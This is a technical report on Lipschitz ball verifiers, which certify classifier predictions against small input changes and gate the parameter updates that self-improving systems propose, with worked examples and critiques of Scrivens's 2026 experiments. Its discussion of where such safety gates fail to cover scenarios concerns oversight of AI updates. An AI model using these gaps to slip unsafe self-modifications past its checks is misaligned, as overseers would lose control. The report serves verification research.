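# Lipschitz ball verifiers: certifying neural network decisions with zero false acceptances, and what this costs in coverage

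## What is being certified and how the result is scored

A Lipschitz ball verifier replaces a computationally demanding check on a neural network with a test that needs little computation. It starts from one case already known to be good and accepts another case only if it is so close to the first that it must also be good. A ball is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre, and an inequality named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz determines how large the ball can be.

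In one dimension, suppose a quantity is 3 units below a limit, and turning a dial changes it by at most 2 units for each unit the dial moves. A turn of 1.5 could bring the quantity to the limit, but any smaller turn is safe in either direction. The 3 is called the margin (m), the 2 is a Lipschitz constant (L), and their quotient, 1.5, is the certified radius (r). A turn of 5 may also be safe, since it might move the quantity away from the limit, but the margin and Lipschitz constant are not enough to prove this, so the test must refuse to certify it.

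The ball can surround an input, such as a photograph, to certify that a network will give the same answer for every slightly altered copy. It can also surround the network's parameters, the numbers set during training, to certify that an updated network still behaves safely.

Certificates for inputs came first and grew out of research on deliberately deceiving classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a conference in 2013) showed how to disguise malicious PDF files from detection software by changing them in small steps, within a set distance of the original. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that changes too slight to notice could flip an image classifier's prediction, and named the altered images adversarial examples. It also derived Lipschitz bounds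 for a network layer by layer, and noted that small bounds would rule such examples out, while large bounds do not settle whether they exist. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal guarantee that a decision cannot change inside a ball around a given input, though for neural networks it covered only a single hidden layer. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) made the calculation efficient enough for large networks. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, March 2026) proposed a ball around parameters instead of inputs, as a gate for systems that repeatedly suggest changes to their own parameters. The gate decides which of those changes go through.

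### Scores, parameters and distance

A classifier gives an input one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. If a photograph gets 4.1 for "cat", 1.1 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fox", the prediction is "cat". The network's parameters determine how it computes these scores, so changing them produces a different network, which may score the same input differently. A small robot controller may have a few hundred parameters, while a large language model has billions.

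Inputs and sets of parameters are both lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, so "close" needs a definition. Two definitions are common, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives both formally. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change. If one number changes by 3, another by 4 and the rest stay the same, the l2 distance is 5 and the l-infinity distance is 4.

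The l-infinity and l2 distances can differ greatly when there are many dimensions. If every pixel of a 28 by 28 grey-scale image (784 pixels) changes by 0.1, the l-infinity distance is 0.1 but the l2 distance is 2.8. If only one pixel changes by 0.1, both distances are 0.1. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret a certified radius of 0.5.

### The Lipschitz condition and the margin

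A function f satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L if, for every pair of points u and v,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L × (distance between u and v).

For f = 3x + 4y, moving one unit of l2 distance changes f by at most 5. A step of 0.6 in x and 0.8 in y achieves exactly that, so 5 is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant L. Under the l-infinity norm, a one-unit step can raise both x and y by 1, so the smallest valid constant is 7. A larger L is still valid but reduces coverage. Setting it to 10 under the l2 norm, for example, halves the certified radius. If L is too small, the guarantee can fail. With L = 4, the l2 condition is false, and a ball built on it may contain bad cases. Much of the work on these verifiers therefore goes into finding a good L.

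The condition applies to a classifier's scores and not to its predicted class. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, explain why: the predicted class jumps from one label to another at a boundary, and no Lipschitz function can jump. The scores move continuously, and the margin records how far they can move before the label flips. For the photograph above it is 4.1 − 1.1 = 3. If the gap between "cat" and each rival can change by at most 2 per unit of change in the image, the radius is again 1.5. (Published formulas usually start from a bound on all the scores together, which brings in a further factor such as √2.)

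Papers define this margin in slightly different ways. Tsuzuku and colleagues subtract the highest rival score from the score of the *true* class, so a wrong prediction has a negative margin. Brau and colleagues subtract the highest rival score from the highest score overall, whichever class that belongs to. Only the second version can be computed once a classifier is in use, because the true label is then unknown.

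For a network that steers a robot, the margin can be a physical distance. Suppose the robot's path stays at least 0.3 units from every obstacle, and no point on the path shifts by more than 40 units per unit of change in the parameters. Then any parameter update shorter than 0.3/40 = 0.0075 keeps the path clear of obstacles.

### Good cases and bad cases

For a ball around an input, each case consists of the input and a stated size of change, ε. The case is good if every change up to ε leaves the predicted class the same, and bad if any such change alters it. The verifier accepts when the certified radius is at least ε. Brau and colleagues state explicitly that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness. If a classifier confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, the prediction "dog" can still have a valid certificate.

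When the ball is around a network's parameters, each case is a proposed new network. The ball is centred on a network that has already passed a full check, and the verifier accepts the new network if its parameters fall inside the ball. A case is good if the safety oracle would pass it. The oracle is the computationally intensive procedure, such as a full simulation, that defines what "safe" means, and its definition can be narrow. In the companion experiments, reported in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) counted a controller for a simulated robot as unsafe if the robot's centre entered an obstacle, on trials drawn from 100 fixed pairs of start and target. For a simulated arm, "safe" meant an average reward of at least −20, which is closer to a standard of competence. The ball's guarantee uses the oracle's definition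 of safety, so for the simulated robot it does not cover any start and target pair outside those 100.

The ball is attractive because checking it is fast. In the robot experiment, the oracle took 410 milliseconds per network and the distance check took 0.01 milliseconds.

### Scoring a test

Scrivens reports that about 19% of random updates to the safe robot controller left it safe when the update scale (σ), the standard deviation of the random change to each parameter, was 0.01. Out of 1,000 such updates, roughly 190 are good and 810 are bad. The table compares three tests on these updates. The counts for the ball are made up for illustration. The learned gate is a small neural network that Scrivens trained on 200 labelled examples, and its counts follow from its average measured rates.

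| Test | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | False acceptance rate (δ) | True-positive rate (TPR) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball verifier (illustrative) | 57 | 133 | 0 | 810 | 0% | 30% | 5.7% |
| Learned gate | 80 | 110 | 300 | 510 | 37% | 42% | 38% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 190 | 0 | 810 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad cases that the test accepts, which is 300 of 810 for the learned gate. The true-positive rate is the share of good cases that it accepts, which is 80 of 190 for the same gate. Coverage is the share of all cases that it accepts, or 380 of 1,000.

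Coverage depends on the mix of good and bad updates as well as on the verifier, so coverage figures from different streams of updates are not comparable. If half of the 1,000 updates were good and the ball verifier still accepted 30% of the good ones, its coverage would rise from 5.7% to 15%.

Research on classifiers that may abstain uses the related terms risk and coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the tension between accuracy and abstention the risk-coverage trade-off. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines risk as the average loss over the *accepted* cases, whereas δ is the fraction of *bad* cases that are accepted. The two can differ widely. The learned gate accepts 37% of the bad updates, but bad updates are so common that they make up 79% of the updates it accepts (300 of 380).

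A sound test never accepts a bad case, and a complete test never rejects a good one. In the table, soundness requires a zero under "bad, accepted" and completeness requires a zero under "good, rejected". Both properties cover every possible case, so a zero in a finite count is consistent with soundness but does not prove it. Terms vary between papers. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verification methods, uses "false negative" for a violation that the verifier misses, which this report calls a false acceptance.

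Meng and colleagues also explain why so few practical methods are both sound and complete. Verifying a deep network exactly is NP-hard, so in practice the worst-case running time of known methods grows very quickly with network size. A designer can usually have two of soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time, and recent methods, like the ball verifier, tend to give up completeness. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) allows a verifier three answers: proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. A complete verifier never returns "inconclusive", whereas a ball verifier returns only "proved" or "inconclusive". The 133 good updates it rejected in the table are therefore cases it could not settle, not cases where it found a fault.

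The gate in the last row of the table has a perfect false acceptance rate but is useless, as Scrivens says of any gate that rejects everything. Real gates do end up this way. In the companion experiments, a second learned gate, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, accepted nothing after step 42 of 500. In one comparison, with the update scale matched to that of the rival gates, the ball recorded no false acceptances and no true ones. It accepted all 500 proposals, again with no false acceptances, only when the updates were far smaller, at a scale of 0.00033. Both runs had zero false acceptances, so only the true-positive rate distinguishes them.

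The true-positive rate is seldom available for inputs, because computing it requires knowing how many inputs are stable at radius ε, and finding that out takes complete verification, which needs a lot of computation. The usual score is certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier also certifies at a stated radius. Suppose the verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 test images, and the classifier mislabels 15 of those 600. Coverage is 60% and certified robust accuracy is 58.5%. As Brau and colleagues note, certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and stable, since some correctly classified images may be stable but uncertified.

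Certified robust accuracy also requires the prediction to be correct, because a verifier can certify a useless classifier. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything never changes its prediction, so a verifier could certify every input at any radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that such constant functions become the best solution when training requires an extremely large radius. With ten equally common classes, this classifier would have 100% coverage but a certified robust accuracy of 10%.

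## Certifying a prediction with a ball around the input

To certify a prediction, a verifier needs a Lipschitz constant L that covers all the network's scores together, and the size of change ε that the prediction must withstand. Whoever deploys the verifier chooses ε and the norm in advance. For each input, the verifier then goes through five steps:

1. Run the network once and read off the scores.
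2. Subtract the second-highest score from the highest to get the margin, m.
3. Multiply L by a norm factor, which is √2 for the l2 norm and 2 for the l-infinity norm.
4. Divide m by the result to get the certified radius, r.
5. If r is at least ε, accept the input and return the predicted class. Otherwise, abstain.

Only the first step takes noticeable computation, and the network already does it to make a prediction. A global L, one that holds for every possible input, needs computing only once. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) ran the certification check on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, in 0.4 seconds.

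### Where the norm factor comes from

Suppose a network scores a photograph 4.1 for "cat", 2.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fox". On a graph, the cat and dog scores give a point 4.1 across and 2.7 up. The prediction can change from "cat" to "dog" only if this point reaches the diagonal line where the two scores are equal. The shortest path to that line lowers the cat score and raises the dog score by 0.7 each, so both end at 3.4. By Pythagoras, the path is √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99 long, which is the margin between the two scores, 1.4, divided by √2. If the point moves by at most L for each unit of change in the photograph, the photograph must change by at least 0.99/L for the prediction to become "dog".

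The same argument works for any scores. Let a be the change in the top score and b the change in a rival's score when the input moves a distance d. The gap between them changes by a − b. Because (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the size of a − b is at most √2 × √(a² + b²), and the Lipschitz condition limits √(a² + b²) to L × d. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L × d. It starts at m or more, so it stays positive whenever

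d < m / (√2 × L) = r.

The two scores could tie at a distance of exactly r, so a conservative implementation, such as the method of Leino and colleagues, accepts only if r is strictly greater than ε.

Under the l-infinity norm, the Lipschitz condition limits each score separately. The top score can fall by L × d while the rival score rises by the same amount, so the gap can shrink by 2 × L × d. For lp norms in general, Brau and colleagues give the factor multiplying L × d as 2^(1 − 1/p), which is √2 at p = 2 and approaches 2 as p grows.

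L has to match the norm too. Replacing √2 with 2 does not turn an l2 constant into an l-infinity constant. If the photograph is a grey-scale image of 784 pixels and the l2 constant is 1, its margin of 1.4 gives an l2 radius of 0.99. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the l2 distance is 28 times that amount, so this radius covers l-infinity changes only up to about 0.035. Using the factor of 2 with the l2 constant would give 0.7, which is 20 times too large. A Lipschitz constant can also use one norm for the input and another for the output, as Luo and colleagues define it. The output norm then determines the factor, and the radius is measured in the input norm.

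The procedure checks only the runner-up because, with one L for all the scores, every gap has the same limit on how fast it can change, so the smallest gap can close first. With a separate constant for each rival, the gap to a lower-ranked class can close first instead. Suppose the cat–dog gap of 1.4 can change by at most 1 per unit of input change, and the cat–fox gap of 3.8 by at most 4. The radius is 1.4 against "dog" and 0.95 against "fox", so the certificate must use 0.95. (These constants bound the gaps directly, so no norm factor applies.) *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a design for large networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, follows this approach. It splits the choice among N classes into N − 1 two-way choices, computes a radius for each and keeps the smallest.

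### The same photograph with two values of L

With L = 1, the photograph's certified l2 radius is 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99. With L = 10, it is about 0.099. A common benchmark radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. At that radius, the verifier would accept the prediction with L = 1 and abstain with L = 10. It would accept this photograph's prediction for any L up to about 7.

The radius 36/255 has a denominator of 255 because image files store colour in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing one of them by 36 levels moves the image by the full radius, as does changing all of them by about 0.65 of a level.

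If the 10 is only a loose upper bound, the verifier may abstain on a stable prediction. A local L, which holds only in a neighbourhood of the input, can let the verifier certify some of these predictions. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes such constants and reports a mean certified radius 6.14 times that from a simple global bound. A certificate from a local constant cannot extend beyond the neighbourhood where that constant holds.

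A margin is only meaningful relative to L. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides all the scores by one number so that the network's stated confidence better matches its accuracy. A developer who applies it after computing L must divide L by the same number. If the adjustment doubles the scores and L isn't updated, the verifier reports twice the true certified radius and may accept bad cases.

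Brau and colleagues show that margins can be misleading. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Abstaining as an extra answer

Leino and colleagues built the accept-or-abstain rule into the network by adding a "reject" output. The network abstains if "reject" has the highest score. In the version with a single L, the "reject" score is the runner-up's score plus √2 × L × ε.

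For the photograph at ε = 36/255, the reject score with L = 1 is 2.7 + 0.2 = 2.9. The "cat" score of 4.1 is higher, so the network answers "cat". With L = 10, the reject score is 2.7 + 2.0 = 4.7, and the network abstains. These are the same decisions as before, because the top score exceeds the reject score exactly when the certified radius exceeds ε. Leino and colleagues' original formula gives each class its own constant and assumes that the top score falls as far as its constant allows while each rival score rises as far as its own allows. They also prove a tighter version, which uses the constant of the gap between the two scores.

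The idea of dividing a margin by a sensitivity is older. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko divided the gap to each rival class by the largest gradient of that gap, its steepest rate of change. This needs no norm factor because the gradient already describes the gap. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues used one constant for the whole network, together with the √2. During training they added √2 × L × ε to every score except that of the true class, so a low loss required the true class to lead by more than that amount. Leino and colleagues put the allowance into a single extra output and calculated it from the predicted class, so the rule also works once the network is in use, when the true class is unknown.

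The verifier cannot distinguish an original input from one that an attacker has altered, but it rejects any alteration smaller than ε that changes the prediction. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph by less than ε and the verifier accepts the altered copy. The certificate covers every image within ε of the copy, including the original, so both must get the same prediction.

Any two accepted inputs no more than 2ε apart must have the same predicted label. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, so its prediction must match each of theirs. This result follows from a theorem of Leino and colleagues, and it limits how large ε can usefully be. If a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are less than 2ε apart, no verifier of this kind can accept both with the correct labels, however good the network is.

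*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to detect attacks. The system refuses any input whose margin is too small and hands it to a fallback, such as a human reviewer for content moderation or a safe stop for a self-driving car. With a valid global L, it refuses every successful attack within ε. For ordinary networks, it uses a local estimate of L instead, which makes the guarantee partial. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the detectors refused every attack tested within the stated radius, but a proof covered only 62–82% of those attacks.

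The refusals can also be expensive. At ε = 0.5, one of the detectors refused 93.6% of unaltered images, a figure that fell to 32.2% when the classifier had been trained on attacked images. (Zhang and colleagues use "true-positive rate" for the share of attacks refused, which corresponds to 1 − δ. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of unaltered inputs refused.)

### Estimating the true-positive rate

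The true-positive rate for inputs is hard to compute because the number of stable predictions is usually unknown, but attacks give an upper bound on it.

An attack searches for a change no larger than ε that makes the network give a wrong answer. If it succeeds on an image that the network had classified correctly, that prediction is unstable. If it fails, the prediction may be stable, or the search may have missed a harmful change. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the stable ones and perhaps some unstable ones. Certified robust accuracy errs in the other direction. Chiron and colleagues write the resulting order as

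certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

All three figures count only images that the network classifies correctly. Among those images, the true-positive rate is certified robust accuracy divided by true robust accuracy. Replacing the unknown denominator with the larger accuracy under attack can only make the fraction smaller, so

TPR ≥ certified robust accuracy / accuracy under attack.

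*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for BRONet-M, an image classifier with built-in Lipschitz bounds. Out of every 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network classified 811 correctly. At ε = 36/255, the verifier certified 699 of those, and 761 stayed correctly classified under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The number of stable, correct predictions is therefore between 699 and 761, so the verifier accepted at least 699/761, or about 92%, of them. The last column of the table gives the same ratio at two larger radii.

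| Radius (l2) | Certified robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Lower bound on TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | about 92% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | about 79% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | about 65% |

BRONet-M uses a variant of the margin formula suited to its last layer, but the calculation works for any sound certificate.

The lower bound may fall because the verifier misses more stable predictions at larger radii, or because the attacks miss more unstable ones. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) saw a similar gap widen in networks that label every pixel of an image, and they point to both causes. The true-positive rate of BRONet-M at 108/255 could therefore be anywhere from 65% to 100%.

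A stronger attack narrows that range, so bounds from papers that use different attacks are hard to compare. For their 2021 network at 36/255, Leino and colleagues report 58.4% certified accuracy and 69.2% accuracy under attack, which gives a lower bound of 84%. They used only one attack method. A weaker attack leaves more survivors, which lowers the bound, and this may explain part of the difference from BRONet-M's 92%.

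The two accuracies must come from the same network, test images, norm and radius. The main results table in *LiST*, for example, gives certified accuracy at radius 36/255 but accuracy under attack at the much larger radius of 0.5. For the network with L = 1, dividing the first (55.9%) by the second (47.5%) would give an impossible true-positive rate of 118%. If the ratio exceeds 100% even when all four match, the certificate is wrong, because the attack has broken predictions that the verifier certified.

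The ratio leaves out predictions that are stable but wrong. To include them, a developer can attack every prediction, right or wrong, and divide the number of certified predictions by the number whose class the attack fails to change.

### What a false acceptance rate of zero means here

With a valid L, the verifier never accepts an input whose prediction could flip under a change within ε, so its false acceptance rate is zero. The error rate among accepted predictions can still be well above zero, because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can be wrong.

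For BRONet-M, the false acceptance rate and the error rate among accepted predictions could be far apart. The network misclassifies 18.9% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the published certified accuracy excludes these mistakes whether or not the verifier certified them. If the verifier certified none of them at 36/255, every accepted prediction would be correct. If it certified them all, it would accept 88.8% of images, and about 21% of the accepted predictions would be wrong. The false acceptance rate would be zero in both cases. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require the true answer to be available when the network is in use, and that no current method comes close to this. Developers can only estimate the error rate of accepted predictions, using labelled test images.

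The guarantee of zero false acceptances also applies only to changes inside the ball, and an l2 ball can exclude changes that people would consider trivial. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 moves it an l2 distance of about 0.217, so a certificate at the benchmark radius of 36/255 (about 0.141) does not cover that change.

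## Certifying an updated network with a ball around its parameters

A ball around an input certifies one fixed network. If a developer retrains that network, or a program adjusts its own parameters, the old certificates may no longer hold. The safety oracle could check every new version, but it is slow. Scrivens instead puts a ball around the parameters, so that most of the work is done once, before any update.

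For a robot that has to drive from a start to a target without hitting anything, the construction has five steps:

1. Fix a list of scenarios, each with a start and a target, and find parameters θ₀ that the safety oracle passes on all of them.
2. Run the robot with θ₀ in every scenario and record how close it comes to an obstacle. The smallest distance on the whole list is the margin, m.
3. Find a Lipschitz constant L for the robot's paths. If the parameters move a distance d from θ₀, no point on any path may shift by more than L × d.
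4. Divide m by L to get the certified radius, r.
5. For each updated network, compute the l2 distance between its parameters and θ₀. If the distance is less than r, accept the update. Otherwise, reject it or send it to the oracle.

The proof is short. Suppose the verifier accepts a network whose parameters lie a distance d from θ₀. At any moment in any listed scenario, the updated robot is at most L × d from where the original robot was at that moment. The original robot was at least m from every obstacle. Since d is less than r, the updated robot's distance from the nearest obstacle is at least

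m − L × d > m − L × r = 0,

so it never reaches one. Every accepted network is safe on the whole list, and the false acceptance rate is zero.

The √2 in the input certificates is needed because a classifier's top score and its rival can both move. It does not appear here because the obstacles stay still. The proof compares updated networks only with θ₀, and only inside the ball, so the Lipschitz bound L need not hold across the whole parameter space, but it must hold in every direction around θ₀ and for every scenario on the list.

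The same argument works for any safety measure that is a number with a limit. For the simulated arm, whose oracle requires an average reward of at least −20, Scrivens reports a margin of 1.59 and an L of 15.75, which give a radius of 0.101.

### A robot controller with 240 parameters

Scrivens tested the construction on a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each moment to the next. The network has four inputs, 12 internal units and two outputs, and steers a robot past three circular obstacles in a square 20 units wide. Scrivens chose θ₀ from 5,000 random sets of parameters by taking the one with the largest margin over 100 scenarios, 0.3260 units.

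Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant L by sampling 300 changes to the parameters and recording how far the paths shifted per unit of change. Of these changes, 250 were in random directions at five sizes and 50 were along single parameters. The largest ratio was about 17.8. Multiplying it by a safety factor of 2.5 gave L = 44.57, so the radius is 0.3260/44.57 = 0.00731.

This L is an estimate, not a proved upper bound, so zero false acceptances are guaranteed in this experiment only if the estimate is high enough. The proof no longer applies if some direction near θ₀ is more than 2.5 times as sensitive as the most sensitive one in the sample. The 50 single-parameter changes left at least 190 of the 240 parameters without an individual test. Proved upper bounds exist for controllers of this size, but they give smaller balls, with a radius of only 0.0021 in one case.

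An update that raises each of the 240 parameters by 0.0003 has an l2 length of 0.0003 × √240 ≈ 0.0046, so the verifier accepts it. If L is valid, no path shifts by more than about 0.21 units, and the robot keeps at least 0.12 units of clearance. Raising each parameter by 0.0005 gives a length of 0.0077, so the verifier rejects the update even if the new controller is safe.

To test the ball, Scrivens sampled 200 sets of parameters inside it, and all 200 were safe. If the samples were independent, this still allows a failure rate of up to about 1.5% at 95% confidence. The test could have revealed a badly wrong L, but it could easily have missed a rare direction in which the parameters become unsafe.

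The verifier's acceptance of all 500 random updates in the main run follows from the update scale. At σ = 0.00033, a typical update to 240 parameters has a length of about 0.0051, or 70% of the radius, and few updates are much longer than that. At σ = 0.01, the scale at which about 19% of updates are safe, the typical length is 0.155. That is 21 times the radius, so the verifier would accept practically nothing. (An appendix to the same paper puts acceptance at about 50% for σ = 0.00033. This does not fit the reported radius, for which 50% acceptance would need a σ of about 0.00047.)

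The 500 updates must have been separate samples around the same θ₀. If each had started where the last one ended, the typical distance from θ₀ would have exceeded the radius by the third update, and the verifier would have started rejecting them.

Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for the oracle, but these figures exclude the time needed to build the ball. If each of the 300 sampled changes needed a full oracle run, finding L took about two minutes. The oracle could have checked all 500 updates directly in under three and a half minutes, so the ball saves a lot of time only if it is used to check many more than 500 updates.

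A radius is also valid only for one particular θ₀, and other networks of the same design can have very different radii. For another controller with 240 parameters, Scrivens reports L = 13.75 and r = 0.0208, a radius nearly three times as large. A developer who moves the centre of the ball has to measure m and L again.

### Why exact verification is harder for parameters

The ball test rejects many safe updates. A complete test would accept every safe update, but it is harder to build for parameters than for inputs. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, attributes this difference to multiplication.

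A tiny network with input x and parameters a and b might compute y = a × b × x. With a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6x, which is linear in x. If x is fixed at 1 and both parameters can vary, the output is a × b, which is not linear because it multiplies two unknowns.

For networks without activation functions, which only multiply and add, the standard verification questions about inputs have efficient solutions. But Wurm proves that when each parameter of such a network can vary within an interval, deciding whether some choice of parameters produces a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. For ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero, confirming that every choice is safe is as hard as showing that such a system has no real solution. Narrowing the intervals does not remove the difficulty.

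These results describe the worst case for a complete test, and the proof relies on parameters that are used in two places in the network. They do not rule out an incomplete test such as the ball verifier, which leaves some safe networks undecided.

### What the guarantee covers

The original robot might pass closer than m to an obstacle, or hit it, from a start that is not on the list. In that case, keeping the parameters close to θ₀ does not guarantee that the updated robot avoids a collision.

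A shorter scenario list can make the verifier look better. The margin m is the smallest distance over all the scenarios, so deleting the scenario with the closest approach raises m and enlarges the ball. The verifier then accepts more updates and still has a false acceptance rate of zero, but its guarantee covers fewer scenarios. Comparing two radii or two acceptance rates therefore requires knowing the scenario list used for each.

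The guarantee also covers only what the oracle tests. Each trial of the robot lasts 200 steps of 0.02 seconds, or four seconds in total, so later collisions do not count. A controller that never moves the robot would pass if every starting position is clear of obstacles.

*Reachability analysis*, as the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes it, verifies a fixed controller over a whole region of starting states. It computes, step by step, a set large enough to contain every state that the controller could reach from that region. If this set avoids the obstacles, the controller is safe from every start in the region. An updated controller needs a new calculation, whereas the parameter ball covers infinitely many controllers at once, but only from the listed starts.

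Scrivens anticipates the objection that a gate should work in unseen scenarios, and replies that classifiers are similarly tied to their training distribution. Statistical theory supports a learned gate's accuracy only on cases like those it was trained on, and the gate needs new training data when conditions change. Within its domain, the ball's guarantee is certain, whereas a learned gate is right only with some probability.

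The reply is fair as a comparison between gates, because the learned gates in the robot experiments were trained on the verdicts of an oracle that also used fixed scenarios, so they had no advantage on new ones. But it does not help a developer who needs to know what the robot will do from a new starting point.

A statistical correction can extend the guarantee to other scenarios if the original ones are a random sample of what the network will face. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) certifies regions of parameter space using a finite set of examples and adds a correction for examples outside that set. At 95% confidence, the correction to a failure rate measured on N independent examples is √(ln 20 / (2N)), or about 0.12 for N = 100.

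A developer could adapt this to the robot by fixing the ball first, then drawing 100 new scenarios at random and measuring the margin of θ₀ in each. If the margin is at least L × r and L is valid for that scenario, every network in the ball is safe there. If all 100 scenarios pass, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that an accepted network fails in at most 12% of new scenarios. An exact calculation for zero failures lowers this bound to 3%, and about 300 scenarios without a failure would lower it to 1%, but no finite sample can lower it to zero.

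Zero false acceptances are possible when the situations are few enough to list completely. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) did this for small grid worlds, including a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They listed every position from which some move could end in a hole, then computed a box around the parameters of a safe network. For any parameters in the box, the network's preferred move is safe at every listed position. The bounds used to compute the box are proved, so this guarantee does not depend on a constant estimated from samples.

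When an update leaves the box, the method moves it back to the nearest point inside rather than rejecting it, so training can continue. After training on a second lake with different holes, the network was still safe everywhere on the first lake. With ordinary training, networks stayed safe on the first lake in only 10% of runs. Both methods reached the maximum score on the second lake. The guarantee requires a finite set of states and a network that always takes its highest-rated move.

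### Acceptances and improvement

Scrivens requires a gate to have "unbounded utility" as well as bounded risk, and measures utility by summing the true-positive rate over successive updates. If a ball accepts half of the safe updates at every step, its total grows without limit, reaching 500,000 after a million steps. This measure helps distinguish the ball from learned gates, whose totals stay finite under certain conditions on their risk.

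Utility is a seriously flawed measure of progress, however, because the true-positive rate counts safe updates, and a safe update may be no better than θ₀, or worse. An infinite total therefore does not ensure infinitely many improvements, contrary to Scrivens's description. A system that proposed θ₀ at every step would have a true-positive rate of 100% and unbounded utility without ever changing. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make a similar point about their own definition of a safe update method, which a method that does nothing satisfies trivially.

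A fixed ball also limits how far the network can change, because the parameters stay within r of θ₀ however many updates the verifier accepts. If L is valid, every listed path therefore stays within m of the original path, by the inequality in the proof. For the 240-parameter controller, m is 0.326 units in a square 20 units wide. If performance changes by at most K per unit of parameter change, the total gain from all accepted updates cannot exceed K × r.

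In one experiment, Scrivens replaced random updates with steps chosen to raise performance. The verifier used a ball with a radius of about 0.04 and accepted all 200 steps. Performance rose from 0.2287 to 0.2355, a gain of about 3%. The parameters finished 95% of the way from the centre of the ball to its edge, which was as far as the search allowed. More accepted steps could have moved the parameters around inside the ball, but hardly any further from the centre. The paper gives no performance figure for the run with 500 random updates.

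A larger certified region does not necessarily allow more improvement. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues searched for the largest region they could certify, the regions most useful for learning the next task appeared early in the search. Later regions were larger, apparently because the search widened the ranges of parameters that hardly affected the output while keeping the ranges of important ones narrow. Anisimov and colleagues likewise note that their certificate does not guarantee that the box contains a network that can reach the goal.

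Improvement therefore needs its own test. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that accepts a change only when there is enough statistical evidence that it raises a chosen score, and that limits the risk of error over the whole sequence of changes. The test does not establish any safety property that the score leaves out. A developer who wants both safety and improvement could run such a test on the updates that the ball verifier accepts. Once the gains inside the ball run out, further progress requires running the oracle again and building a new ball around the improved network, which is called ball chaining.

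## Why zero false acceptances can go with a positive acceptance rate

A test can accept some good cases and no bad ones only if good cases sometimes fall in a region where bad cases never do. Let P⁺ be the probability distribution of the good cases and P⁻ that of the bad ones. If a test accepts every case in a region A and rejects the rest, its true-positive rate is P⁺(A) and its false acceptance rate is P⁻(A). It therefore needs a region with

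P⁻(A) = 0 and P⁺(A) > 0.

Suppose an update is a single number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and safe if it is below 0.5. A test that accepts θ below 0.4 accepts no unsafe updates and 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the safe ones. A ball verifier can produce this test with a ball centred on θ₀ = 0.2, which has a margin of 0.3 because it is 0.3 below the limit. With a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, which is larger than necessary, the radius is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, so the ball runs from 0 to 0.4. The smallest valid constant, 1, would give a radius of 0.3 and accept every safe update.

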